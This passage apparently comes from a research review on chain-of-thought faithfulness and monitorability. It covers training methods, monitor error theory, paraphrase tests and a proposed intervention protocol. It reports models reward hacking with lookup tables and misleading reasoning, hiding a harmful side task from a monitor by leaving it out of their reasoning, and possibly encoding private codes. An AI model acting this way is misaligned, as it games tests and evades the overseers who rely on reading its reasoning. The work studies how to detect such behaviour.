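Jia and colleagues try to stop training from rewarding shortcuts that bypass the written reasoning. Their methods do not guarantee that the carrier claim holds at test time, because the model can still attend freely to its prompt when it answers.

In the standard method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program checks the answers, and an update to the weights makes the better responses more likely. Jia and colleagues leave the responses and rewards alone and modify only the update. They compare four ways of doing so:

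- The update mask blocks attention from answer tokens to prompt tokens while the algorithm computes the update. The model wrote its responses with full attention, so the update uses slightly different probabilities from the ones that produced them.
- The gradient mask leaves all the probabilities as they were, but blocks the part of the learning signal that would travel back from the answer to the prompt through attention.
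- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT shifts the prompt's vectors slightly in the direction that harms the model most, and trains the model to do well anyway.

CoT Gradient replaces each multiplication by a weight matrix W with

Y = (X ⊙ m) W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) stop(W)

where X holds the vectors at all positions, and m is 1 at positions in the chain and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means that each vector is multiplied by its own entry of m, and stop(W) means that the algorithm treats W as a constant. The result is numerically the same as XW, but the update can't directly teach the answer positions to copy from the prompt. It can still do so indirectly, because every position uses the same weights.

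FACT computes its shift as

δ = ε × sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's vectors and ε sets the size of the shift. It therefore trains the answer to be insensitive to small changes in the prompt's vectors, which is close to what Grad-DE measures. A better Grad-DE score after FACT is weaker evidence of a general improvement than a change in behaviour would be.

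#### Hinted arithmetic

The first test used Gemma3-1B and the arithmetic problems with a professor's guess. A model that always copies the guess gets about 75 percent right, and most of the methods levelled off near that score. With standard training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but rarely mentioned them. All four modified updates made the guessed number appear in the chain much more often.

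That count is ambiguous, because a chain that solves the problem without using the hint will also contain the guessed number whenever the guess is right. Jia and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They changed the guessed number in either the prompt or the chain and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved. If K_C is the KL divergence after changing the chain and K_P the divergence after changing the prompt, the score is

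(K_C − K_P) / (K_C + K_P)

With K_C = 0.3 and K_P = 0.1, for example, the score is 0.5. The score became increasingly negative under standard training, so the prompt came to influence the answer more than the chain did. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks, and improved less consistently with FACT. When the score is near zero, the prompt still has about as much influence as the chain, so these models are closer to satisfying the carrier claim but don't satisfy it.

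CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong, which suggests that it relied on the guess less.

#### Code repair

Here the model had to fix a faulty program, and the reward depended only on tests included in the prompt. The model could cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test. Gemma3-4B learned to do this whichever update Jia and colleagues used. Its programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones.

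After standard training, the chain almost never revealed the lookup table and instead described ordinary debugging. The gradient mask had the same problem, possibly because it blocks learning only through the attention link. The answer can still attend to the tests in the prompt, and the update can still change how the network uses that information. With CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, the chain usually contained the lookup table before the answer did. The results were similar for Gemma3-12B.

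None of the methods stopped the cheating, but they made it visible to an overseer who reads the written reasoning, which is useful whether or not the carrier claim holds.

#### Mathematics without hints in training

In the final test, Jia and colleagues examined whether the effect extends to hints absent from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They compared only CoT Gradient with standard training because the two masks are too computationally demanding with long responses.

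The models trained with CoT Gradient and with standard training were about equally accurate without hints, and they followed wrong hints about equally often. But as standard training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, about 90 percent of the chains of thought in which the model followed a hint showed at least implicit signs of it.

### Discarding old reasoning

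*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes another method with "Markovian" in its name, which limits what the model keeps of its earlier reasoning but leaves the prompt intact. The method is meant to reduce the compute needed for long chains, because attention's total compute grows with the square of a chain's length.

In their system, Delethink, the model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software deletes everything except the prompt and the last m tokens:

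start of chunk k + 1 = P ⊕ (last m tokens of chunk k)

In the main experiments, m was 4,000. Each chunk after the first therefore adds 4,000 new tokens, and five chunks allow 24,000 in total. The software also keeps the first hundred tokens of the chain, because they may contain a plan.

Delethink then clears the cache and re-encodes the remaining text. Unlike MEMENTO, it keeps no activations from deleted reasoning, so later reasoning can depend on the deleted text only through the words that remain. Aghajohari and colleagues contrast this with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, but information from older tokens can persist in the vectors of newer ones.

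Delethink therefore guarantees that the model keeps no hidden state from one chunk to the next. It does not enforce the carrier claim, because every chunk includes the prompt and the model can copy a hint from it at any time.

Reinforcement learning encourages the model to leave itself useful text near the end of each chunk. The reward is 1 for a correct answer within the token limit and 0 otherwise. Aghajohari and colleagues turned off the penalty for drifting from the original model's language, so their training objective, unlike that of Viteri and colleagues, had no term to keep the text ordinary.

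On three mathematics competitions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with Delethink matched or beat one trained conventionally with the same 24,000-token limit. Conventional training with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 percentage points lower than Delethink, so the later chunks contributed. For chains averaging about 95,000 tokens, training on one H100 processor would take an estimated 7 months with Delethink and 27 without it.

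Some models can work this way without special training. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS 120B was correct in most attempts on 161 problems with chunks of 16,000 tokens and on 159 with its full chain. For Qwen3-30B, the count was 138 either way.

How much these models rely on the text they carry over is less clear. In one group of models, cutting that text from 7,000 to 1,000 tokens barely changed accuracy. The last 1,000 tokens may have contained everything important, but the models still had the question and could have redone some of the lost work.

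Crosswords make it harder to redo the work, since a model has to remember every word it has already found. With chunks, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 grids but worse on 14-by-14 grids. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) notes that compressing a model's context doesn't by itself produce a Markovian state. After deletion, the model can use only the text it keeps, but that text may lack something it needs, such as a word it had already found.

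## If the text carries everything, can a reader tell what it carries?

A chain of thought can determine a model's answer without telling a reader why the model gave it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a training procedure that illustrates this. One model learns from ordinary chains that work towards an answer. Another learns from identical chains, but its prompts contain the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning to support it. A reader who saw only the training chains could predict the answer equally well in both cases, but couldn't tell which model had been given it in advance.

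### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues describe the tokens of a chain as a state that the model uses to continue a computation. They distinguish this from what the tokens mean to someone reading them as English. Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but might do several calculations mentally before writing anything and might use private abbreviations, so an observer could easily misread the board.

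Their worked example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which arise in many counting problems. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number depends on all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

The sixth number is therefore 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. At each step the program reads the numbers so far and appends the next.

Levy and colleagues use this program to illustrate two misconceptions. One is that the written steps are complete. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 contains everything the program needs to get 42, but none of the multiplications, and a different method could have produced the same list. A program could also compute two numbers per step and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. (Levy and colleagues give the intermediate values as 1, 2, 5, which doesn't fit their description.)

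The model may also use the tokens to encode something other than what a reader takes them to mean. Suppose the program adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. The record is now 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program still reports 42, but anyone who takes the numbers at face value will be wrong about all of them.

### What the argument proves

These examples prove that a text can carry a computation without explaining it, but they don't show how often language models write such text. The recursion that Levy and colleagues start from applies to any function that takes a text and appends to it, including one that uses every word in its ordinary sense. Their state includes the prompt, so the recursion is also the full-state claim and doesn't settle whether the chain alone carries the answer.

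They go further when they state that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of the computation. The studies they cite support only the weaker claim that a reader can't assume a chain is faithful. Some chains omit influences on the answer, and some models can reach correct answers after irrelevant text.

An incomplete record can still be useful. Anyone who knows the formula can check 42 against the earlier Catalan numbers without knowing how the program did its multiplications. In principle, a reader could also discover a fixed code by comparing several shifted records with the reported answers and noticing that they always differ by 10. A code spread across ordinary prose could be much harder to find.

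Levy and colleagues leave open whether natural language is a special case. Models first learn to predict human writing, which may lead them to use words as people do, and a private code might take extra computation. But the tokens have to both support the computation and explain it to the reader, and the most useful state for the model may not be the clearest explanation. The answer depends on what particular models have learned, so it has to be measured.

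### How much a monitor can learn

Mutual information cannot detect the shift by 10. Because the shift is reversible, the two records contain exactly the same information about the answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore separate how much information a chain contains from how much of it a real monitor can use. The information that a chain adds about the answer is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because it divides into a part about Y, the property the monitor wants to predict, and a part about everything else:

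I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | P, Y)

Only the first part helps the monitor.

Even when the useful part is large, a real monitor may do worse than an ideal one. Anwar and colleagues identify two sources of error:

- The information gap is the average KL divergence between the model's actual answer probabilities, given the prompt and chain, and the monitor's estimate of them. Someone who reads 52 in the shifted record and expects the answer to be 52 has a large information gap.
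- The elicitation error is the average KL divergence between the correct judgement of an answer and the monitor's judgement of it. A monitor that knows exactly what program the model will write but doesn't recognise the cheating has a large elicitation error.

If these are G and E, the monitor's accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most √(2(G + E)). If G and E are both 0.01 nats, the shortfall could be as much as 20 percentage points.

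Using the model itself to predict its answers removes the information gap by construction. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning is best monitored by a copy of itself. But an overseer could predict an answer this way without understanding any of the chain. The theory also covers only properties of the answer, not how the model reached it, such as whether it took the answer from a hint. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to monitoring a computation or the model itself.

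#### Training models that could cheat

In their main experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with faulty rewards. In the Python task, programs only had to pass two visible tests, while a third was hidden. In the mathematics task, any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer. In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and earned the reward whenever the result compiled, even if it lacked substance. Another Qwen model read the prompt and chain of thought and judged whether the solution was genuine.

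On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor became much less accurate even when the reward did not depend on the chain. The models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the fault. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the chain ends with the conclusion that half of a melting snowball remains, but the model then answers −50. A monitor that relies on this chain would predict ½, so the failure looks like an information gap, although Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models.

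Rewarding the models for chains that the monitor judged genuine made the monitor less accurate still, on all three tasks. The researchers then added a reward for chains that were informative about the answer:

ln π(a | p, c) − ln [average of π(a | p, c′)]

Here π is the model's probability for its answer a, c is the chain before that answer, and the average covers all 16 chains c′ that the model wrote for the same prompt. If the answer has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4. This reward kept the monitor accurate on the Python and mathematics tasks and largely prevented cheating there. On the Lean task, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

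GPT-5.4-mini scored the final models' chains for coverage and legibility from 0 to 4. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, so the table shows only coverage.

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, approval and informative chains | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The near-perfect legibility scores show that text can be easy to follow and still leave out most of what led to the answer. Coverage scores can mislead too. On the mathematics task, rewarding the model for getting the monitor's approval raised coverage by more than a point while the monitor became less accurate.

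The estimated information was also an inconsistent guide to the monitor's accuracy. In the runs that rewarded approval, the two rose and fell together on the Python and mathematics tasks (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87) but not on the Lean task (−0.10). These experiments show what training can do to small models when cheating is easy to find. They are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere, because the researchers encouraged cheating with examples in the Python task and hints in the mathematics task.

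A model could also earn the informativeness reward by stating its answer in the chain, which would make the answer predictable without explaining it. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with the same kind of reward. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8 percent of chains contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt said that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1 percent. A judge model classified only about 1 percent of chains as deliberate gaming, and the estimated information rose only modestly. But the repetition suggests that telling a model what the reward measures can lead it to announce its answer.

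Training a model to be brief can also remove explanations from its reasoning. In a longer version of the work, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer tokens, which cut the median chain from 886 tokens to 256. Accuracy (45 and 46 percent) and legibility stayed about the same, but coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could do without some steps that a reader would have needed. Further training with the informativeness reward brought coverage back to 0.86 but lengthened the median chain to 598 tokens.

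### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

A paraphrase test checks for private codes more directly. The experimenter has another model reword the chain, then checks whether the original model still gives the same answers. If c is the original chain and c* the paraphrase, the effect of the wording is

TV(Pr(A | p, c), Pr(A | p, c*))

This formula follows from the definition of the reader claim, which is that the exact wording adds nothing once the reader has understood the chain. The prompt stays the same, so a result of zero does not show how much the prompt affects the answer directly.

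A paraphrase can only disrupt a code that depends on wording. The shifted Catalan numbers would survive an ordinary paraphrase, because a careful paraphraser preserves numbers. Redwood Research describes a stronger version that removes anything without a clear meaning to humans. For example, it might replace a 20-digit number that nothing in the context explains with a random one. This version might alter the shifted numbers.

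If the reasoning is paraphrased only at the end, the model could reason in a private code and then state its conclusion plainly, and the paraphrase would preserve that conclusion. Redwood Research therefore suggests paraphrasing after every step or every few steps, which takes a lot of compute because the model has to recompute its stored activations each time. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak model may lose important content, while a copy of the model under test might help preserve the code. A model that used a code only on rare, high-stakes occasions could still pass the test.

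When a paraphrase lowers accuracy, the cause may be that it lost some of the text's plain meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that accuracy falls when chains are paraphrased, and that the paraphrases lose expressions of doubt, such as "wait, that may be wrong", which often lead models to go back and correct themselves. This result shows that models are sensitive to style, but it does not show that they use a code.

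#### Results for recent models

The AI developer Anthropic ran a different paraphrase test on Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 9,000 chains that an earlier version of the model had written for mathematics problems. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on the original chains and another copy on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics test. Anthropic concludes that most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning is probably understandable to humans.

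This result is reassuring but indirect, because neither copy was the finished model working from its own paraphrased reasoning. If the finished model did use a code, the copy might not have learned it in a short round of training, in which case the scores would still have matched. The test also covered only mathematics. Redwood Research wrote in November 2026 that it is unclear how much paraphrasing affects current models.

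A model can hide something from a reader without a code by leaving it out of its reasoning, and no paraphrase test would detect the omission. Anthropic also told Mythos Preview to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The model succeeded in roughly 4 to 5 percent of attempts, more often than earlier Claude models, and its advantage came from keeping the side task out of its reasoning.

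Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser, more jargon-heavy and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. But on mathematics and physics problems with known solution paths, the model wrote out a recognisable path about as often as other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute found that it obeyed restrictions on its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 64 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Mythos Preview and 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither document lists a paraphrase test among its evaluations.

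### When the visible text is a summary

Many users of commercial models never see the chain of thought. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is always a summary, and a setting can omit even that. OpenAI says in its developer guide that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but can provide a summary. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide gives preventing misuse as a reason for the change. It also explains that customers pay for the full reasoning, so the number of tokens on the bill doesn't match the number they see.

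The model answers from the raw chain, so the summary isn't a carrier of the answer at all. Editing it would leave that answer unchanged, much as editing the intermediate sentences would in MarCos. If the summariser works only from the prompt and the chain, the data-processing inequality also applies:

I(Y; summary | P) ≤ I(Y; C | P)

Even an ideal monitor can't do better with the summary than with the chain, and may do worse. If a hint is missing from a summary, either the model never wrote about it or the summariser left it out, and the user can't tell which. A summary can also be clearer than the chain it came from, so its legibility is weak evidence about the model's own reasoning.

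Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response, and the developer's software sends it back unchanged in later turns. Later answers can then depend on text that the user has but can't read. For the user, this text is hidden state, although Anthropic can decrypt it. An outside researcher with only the summary can't place the raw chain after a different prompt or have it paraphrased, so they can't run most of the tests that would show what the chain carries. Outside researchers can get the full chains by arrangement, and the UK AI Security Institute had them when it tested Mythos 5.

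## What experiment would settle the question for a given model?

No published study appears to have used the same chains of thought to measure hidden state, the prompt's direct effect and the role of exact wording. The protocol proposed below combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested the combination.

A task from *Thought Branches* would suit this experiment. Qwen3-8B reads a job description and a résumé of about 1,150 tokens, reasons in writing, and answers yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. The prompts for a given résumé differ only in the candidate's name, which suggests whether the person is a woman or a man and whether they are Black or White. In the eight cases that the researchers analysed, the model said yes 46 percent of the time on average, so changing the name could make a yes more or less likely. A direct effect of the name would also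 be objectionable, unlike a direct effect of a request for French.

### Five conditions

Let p be a prompt containing a name, and p′ the same prompt with a different name. Let c be a chain of thought that the model wrote after p, and c* a paraphrase of c. The experimenter collects the model's answers in five conditions.

| Condition | Text | Activations | A difference from condition 2 suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
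| 1. Original | p, c | Kept from when the model wrote c | Hidden state |
| 2. Re-encoded | p, c | Recomputed from the text | (reference) |
| 3. Changed prompt | p′, c | Recomputed from the text | A direct effect of the name |
| 4. Chain alone | c | Recomputed from the text | Some use of the prompt, or a reaction to unusual input |
| 5. Paraphrase | p, c* | Recomputed from the text | Dependence on exact wording |

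Condition 2 is the reference because each of the others differs from it in one respect. Comparing condition 1 directly with condition 3 would mix the effect of the name with the effect of recomputing the activations.

For a plain transformer that keeps all its text, conditions 1 and 2 should agree except for rounding. Comparing them mainly tests the system around the model, such as software that deletes old reasoning.

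The distance between conditions 2 and 3 is E(c), the direct effect for that chain. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) uses the term "controlled direct effect" for an effect of this kind, where the intermediate variable is fixed at a chosen value. Averaging the signed differences over the chains the model writes after p gives the natural direct effect.

Condition 4 is the hardest to interpret, because it removes the résumé and the question along with the name. The result of condition 5 depends on how well the paraphrase preserves the meaning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, GPT-5.1 judged 92 percent of paraphrased logic chains, 93 percent of mathematics chains and 98 percent of science chains equivalent to the originals. If the other 8 percent of logic paraphrases all reversed the answer, the average distance would be 0.08 even if the model used no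 private code. The experimenter should therefore check each paraphrase and discard those that change the meaning. Agreement between conditions 2 and 5 doesn't rule out a code. Redwood Research points out that one could in principle train a small model to hide arbitrary data in ordinary sentences in a way that survives paraphrasing.

Condition 1 requires a copy of the stored activations, which means controlling the software that runs the model. The other conditions require access to the raw chain and a way to replace it with other text. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) left out proprietary frontier models because their interfaces do not allow this. Anyone can run the whole protocol on an open-weight model, but running it on the strongest closed models requires the developer's cooperation.

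### Choosing the chains

Comparing conditions 2 and 3 tests the carrier claim only if the model could have written the chain c after either name. A chain that includes the name or uses "he" for the candidate doesn't qualify.

Reasoning that doesn't fit the prompt can distort the result in either direction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another in which the agent had acted differently. With 90 percent of the reasoning in place, the action that the reasoning had led to had an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.97 when the prompt and reasoning led to the same action. The gap of 0.30 could be a direct effect of the prompt or a reaction to reasoning that makes no sense after that prompt.

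In *Thought Branches*, mismatched text had too little effect. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models considering blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or context, barely changed the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point changed it much more, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

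Models rarely recognise that someone has edited their reasoning. When Napa and colleagues warned four open-weight models that this might have happened, the models' judgements were mostly only slightly better than chance, even when half the chain was missing. Without a warning, they were no better than chance. This makes it less likely that a model would react deliberately to the experiment, but a model can disregard a sentence that fits badly without being able to report that anything is wrong.

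The experimenter can take half the chains from each prompt and discard any that contain words the model would be very unlikely to write after the other name. This has to happen before anyone looks at the answers.

As with the backflow test, a chain that ends by stating the answer reveals little, because the model usually repeats that answer. Cutting the chain off earlier would leave the answer less settled, but a model that hasn't finished reasoning should still use its prompt, so a direct effect after a partial chain is not evidence against the carrier claim. Partial chains are better for finding where an influence enters the text.

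*Thought Branches* did this with 40 multiple-choice questions for which a professor's hint made a DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. The researchers removed the hint from each question and added longer and longer portions of a chain that had followed the hint without mentioning it. The share of hinted answers mostly rose gradually as the portions grew, so the hint seems to have acted through many small changes to the text. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in chains written with the hint.

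The choice of questions may have inflated the effect slightly. The researchers compared 100 answers with the hint and 100 without. If the true probability were near 0.5 in both cases, chance alone would produce a rise of at least 10 points about 8 percent of the time. Using one set of answers to select questions and a new set to measure the effect avoids this problem.

### Randomising the prompt

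Suppose a company's records showed that the same chain led to "yes" more often for one name than for another. The recruiters who handled candidates with that name might have used a different version of the model, so the name and the answer would be related through a shared cause even if the model ignored the name. To rule this out, the experimenter chooses the chain first and then tosses a coin before each run to decide which name goes in the prompt.

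The order of the runs should be random too, because one request to a server can affect the next. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, which by default stores earlier conversations for reuse. Repeating the same 80 tasks on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B changed the output of 20 to 29 percent of them, depending on task order. If all the runs with one name came before all the runs with the other, this kind of effect could be mistaken for an effect of the name.

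### Controls

A positive control shows that the experiment can detect an effect known to exist. For hidden state, a model trained with MEMENTO is the obvious choice because it keeps activations computed from deleted text. The experimenter could put a random "yes" or "no" in a block of reasoning, have the software delete the block, and ask the model for the word. If the remaining text is re-encoded, the model can only guess. With the original activations it should do better, although Kontonis and colleagues showed only that a separate network can read such information, not that the model can report it. For the direct effect, the experimenter can swap the letters of two answer options in the prompt, as in the Canberra example.

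For a negative control, the experimenter can use a model trained to answer from its chain alone and delete the prompt before the model answers. Conditions 2 and 3 then give the model identical input, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the equipment or a mistake in the procedure.

The five conditions could also agree because the model answers yes for every candidate. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* checks whether a chain's content matters by replacing the chain with ones from unrelated tasks. In the résumé task, a chain that argues for rejecting the candidate would be a more natural replacement.

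### How many answers are enough?

With only two possible answers, the total variation distance is the difference between two probabilities of "yes". If the experimenter estimates each probability from n answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(q₁(1 − q₁)/n + q₂(1 − q₂)/n)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two probabilities. This is largest when both are 0.5, where 400 answers per condition give 0.035. A difference has to reach about 0.07 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference, the experimenter needs the difference to be about 0.10. For a true difference of 0.05, the same chance takes about 1,570 answers per condition.

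Testing each of the four comparisons with condition 2 at the 5 percent level could produce at least one false alarm up to 20 percent of the time, so testing each at the 1.25 percent level is safer.

Estimated distances are also biased upwards, because a distance cannot be negative. When the two conditions are identical, the estimate from 400 answers each still averages

0.035 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.028

With four equally likely options instead of two, the distance averages 0.049. Adding more chains makes this error look more like a real effect. Over 100 chains with two options and no effect, the average distance would still be about 0.028, but its standard error would be only 0.002, so it would appear 13 standard errors above zero.

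One remedy is a permutation test. For each chain, a program pools the answers from both conditions, deals them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance. Repeating this many times shows what average distance to expect from chance. Another is to estimate the squared distance and subtract the part due to sampling:

(q̂₁ − q̂₂)² − q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/(n − 1) − q̂₂(1 − q̂₂)/(n − 1)

Here q̂₁ and q̂₂ are the observed shares of "yes" answers. This estimate can be negative for a single chain, but it is correct on average.

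Someone with the model's weights can often avoid sampling. If the answer is a single token, they can read the probability the model assigns to "yes" directly. Testing 300 chains in five conditions then takes 1,500 readings instead of 600,000 sampled answers.

The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between chains, and a bootstrap can estimate it. A program draws a new set of 300 chains from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average effect. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of these averages form a confidence interval. The program has to resample whole chains, not individual answers. If the effect of the name varies between chains with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 20 chains has a standard error of at least 0.045, however many answers each chain provides. If several chains concern the same résumé, the program should resample résumés.

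A bootstrap interval for the distance almost never includes zero, because the recalculated distances cannot be negative. The interval should therefore be for the signed difference or the corrected squared distance.

### Noise from the computer

Servers process several requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters 3,380 questions and had it always choose the most likely token, which removes deliberate randomness. Restarting the program changed 25 percent of the texts and changed whether the answer was right for 1.38 percent of the questions. Sending the same questions in a different order raised the share of questions whose correctness changed to 1.72 percent. If each change in correctness counts as a distance of 1, two identical conditions would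 differ by about 0.017 on average.

The noise should be lower when the chain is fixed and the model writes only a short answer. Server settings that should make no difference changed at most 0.41 percent of Rane's results on MMLU, where answers are short, but 4.5 to 6.5 percent on competition mathematics. Reading probabilities directly should reduce the noise further. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the most likely token varied with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.005 in one common 16-bit format, and less than 0.001 in another. Such a small shift can reverse the model's choice when "yes" and "no" are almost tied, but it barely changes the measured probability.

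The amount of noise is uncertain, because Rane's pairs of runs with identical settings disagreed on anywhere from 25 to 62 questions. When only the pair that disagreed least set the expected noise level, the test wrongly rejected a third run with the same settings. Rane therefore recommends at least three repeats. Another option is to use batch-invariant kernels, routines that add numbers in the same order however the server groups its requests. They made every repeat identical, and the model ran only about 4 percent slower.

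Repeating each condition is not enough to estimate the noise in the comparison between conditions 1 and 2. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared cached activations with recomputed ones while sending one request at a time. Once the researchers restored the cache to the same state, each method gave identical results every time, but the two methods still differed from each other. For Qwen2.5-7B, they diverged in 37 percent of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83 percent with 4-bit weights. An experimenter who relied on repeats would find no noise and might mistake this difference for evidence of hidden state.

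Higher precision can separate rounding errors from information left over from a deleted block of reasoning. The differences in text that Chodavarapu and Xu found at 16 bits disappeared at 32 bits, whereas the leftover information would remain. Rounding errors also may not cancel out over many questions. In Chodavarapu and Xu's 16-bit tests, the cached version was more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, although *Same Request, Different Answer* found no detectable overall change in accuracy.

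### Showing that there is no effect

A nonsignificant result would not show that the effect is absent, because an experiment with 400 answers per condition would miss a true difference of 0.05 about 70 percent of the time.

An equivalence test checks whether any difference between conditions is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The experimenter then tests whether the data rule out a difference above the margin and whether they rule out one below minus the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With 400 answers per condition and probabilities near 0.5, that interval extends 0.058 either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside a margin of 0.05. About 1,700 answers per condition would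 give an 80 percent chance of success at that margin if there were no difference.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. One of Rane's server settings changed accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.73, which excludes zero but lies within his one-point margin. In their study of training, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also used a small equivalence margin to decide when a change in distance was practically zero.

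The margin should apply to each chain's distance as well as to the overall share of "yes", because opposite effects can cancel out in the overall share. When Rane stored the cache at lower precision, 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so accuracy hardly changed.

### Why a log of past conversations is not enough

A researcher who can't insert text may still have a log of prompts, chains and answers. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit on what such a log can show when C is a continuous variable. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time for every process in which P and A are independent given C, it also has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any particular dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5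 percent of the time.

A chain of thought is not continuous, but *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the difficulty of testing conditional independence depends on whether the same value of C turns up more than once. Suppose we have a list of 16 million records from a model that does use its prompt directly, with a different chain in every record, and a second process that picks records from this list at random. In the second process, the chain identifies the record and so fixes both the prompt and the answer, which makes P and A independent given C. Yet a sample of 400 records from the list looks just like 400 conversations with the real model, unless it contains the same record twice. A test that seldom raises a false alarm on samples from the list will therefore seldom detect the direct effect in the real model.

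Kim and colleagues' bound on the probability of detection is

αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J

where α is the false-alarm rate, n is the number of conversations, J is the length of the list, and ρ is the probability that J chains are all different. With α = 0.05, n = 400, J = 16 million and ρ practically 1, the bound is 0.06.

Tests can do better if the researcher makes assumptions. Shah and Peters propose predicting each of the two variables from the third and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. For a log of conversations, one predictor would use the chain to estimate which name was in the prompt, and another would use it to estimate the probability of a "yes" answer. The test is valid only if both predictions are close enough to the true probabilities, which is hard to verify for long texts. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* reports that popular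 tests often fail for reasons that Shah and Peters' theorem does not seem to explain.

An intervention avoids much of the problem because the experimenter uses the same chain hundreds of times and chooses the prompt by coin toss each time. For that chain, the experimenter only has to test whether the two sets of answers differ, and an ordinary permutation test can do this without assumptions about language. Kim and colleagues similarly describe how tests can be valid for any sample size when the researcher knows how one of the variables depends on C.

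The intervention can't rule out a direct effect in some other chain or prompt. If none of 300 randomly chosen chains shows one, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of similar chains would. This bound covers only effects large enough to detect and names the experimenter tried.

### What each result would show

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A control fails | None until the experimenter finds the fault |
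| 1 and 2 differ at 16 bits but agree at 32 bits | The difference comes from rounding |
| 1 and 2 still differ at 32 bits | The system has hidden state relative to the text it keeps |
| 1 and 2 are equivalent | Any effect of hidden state is smaller than the margin for these chains |
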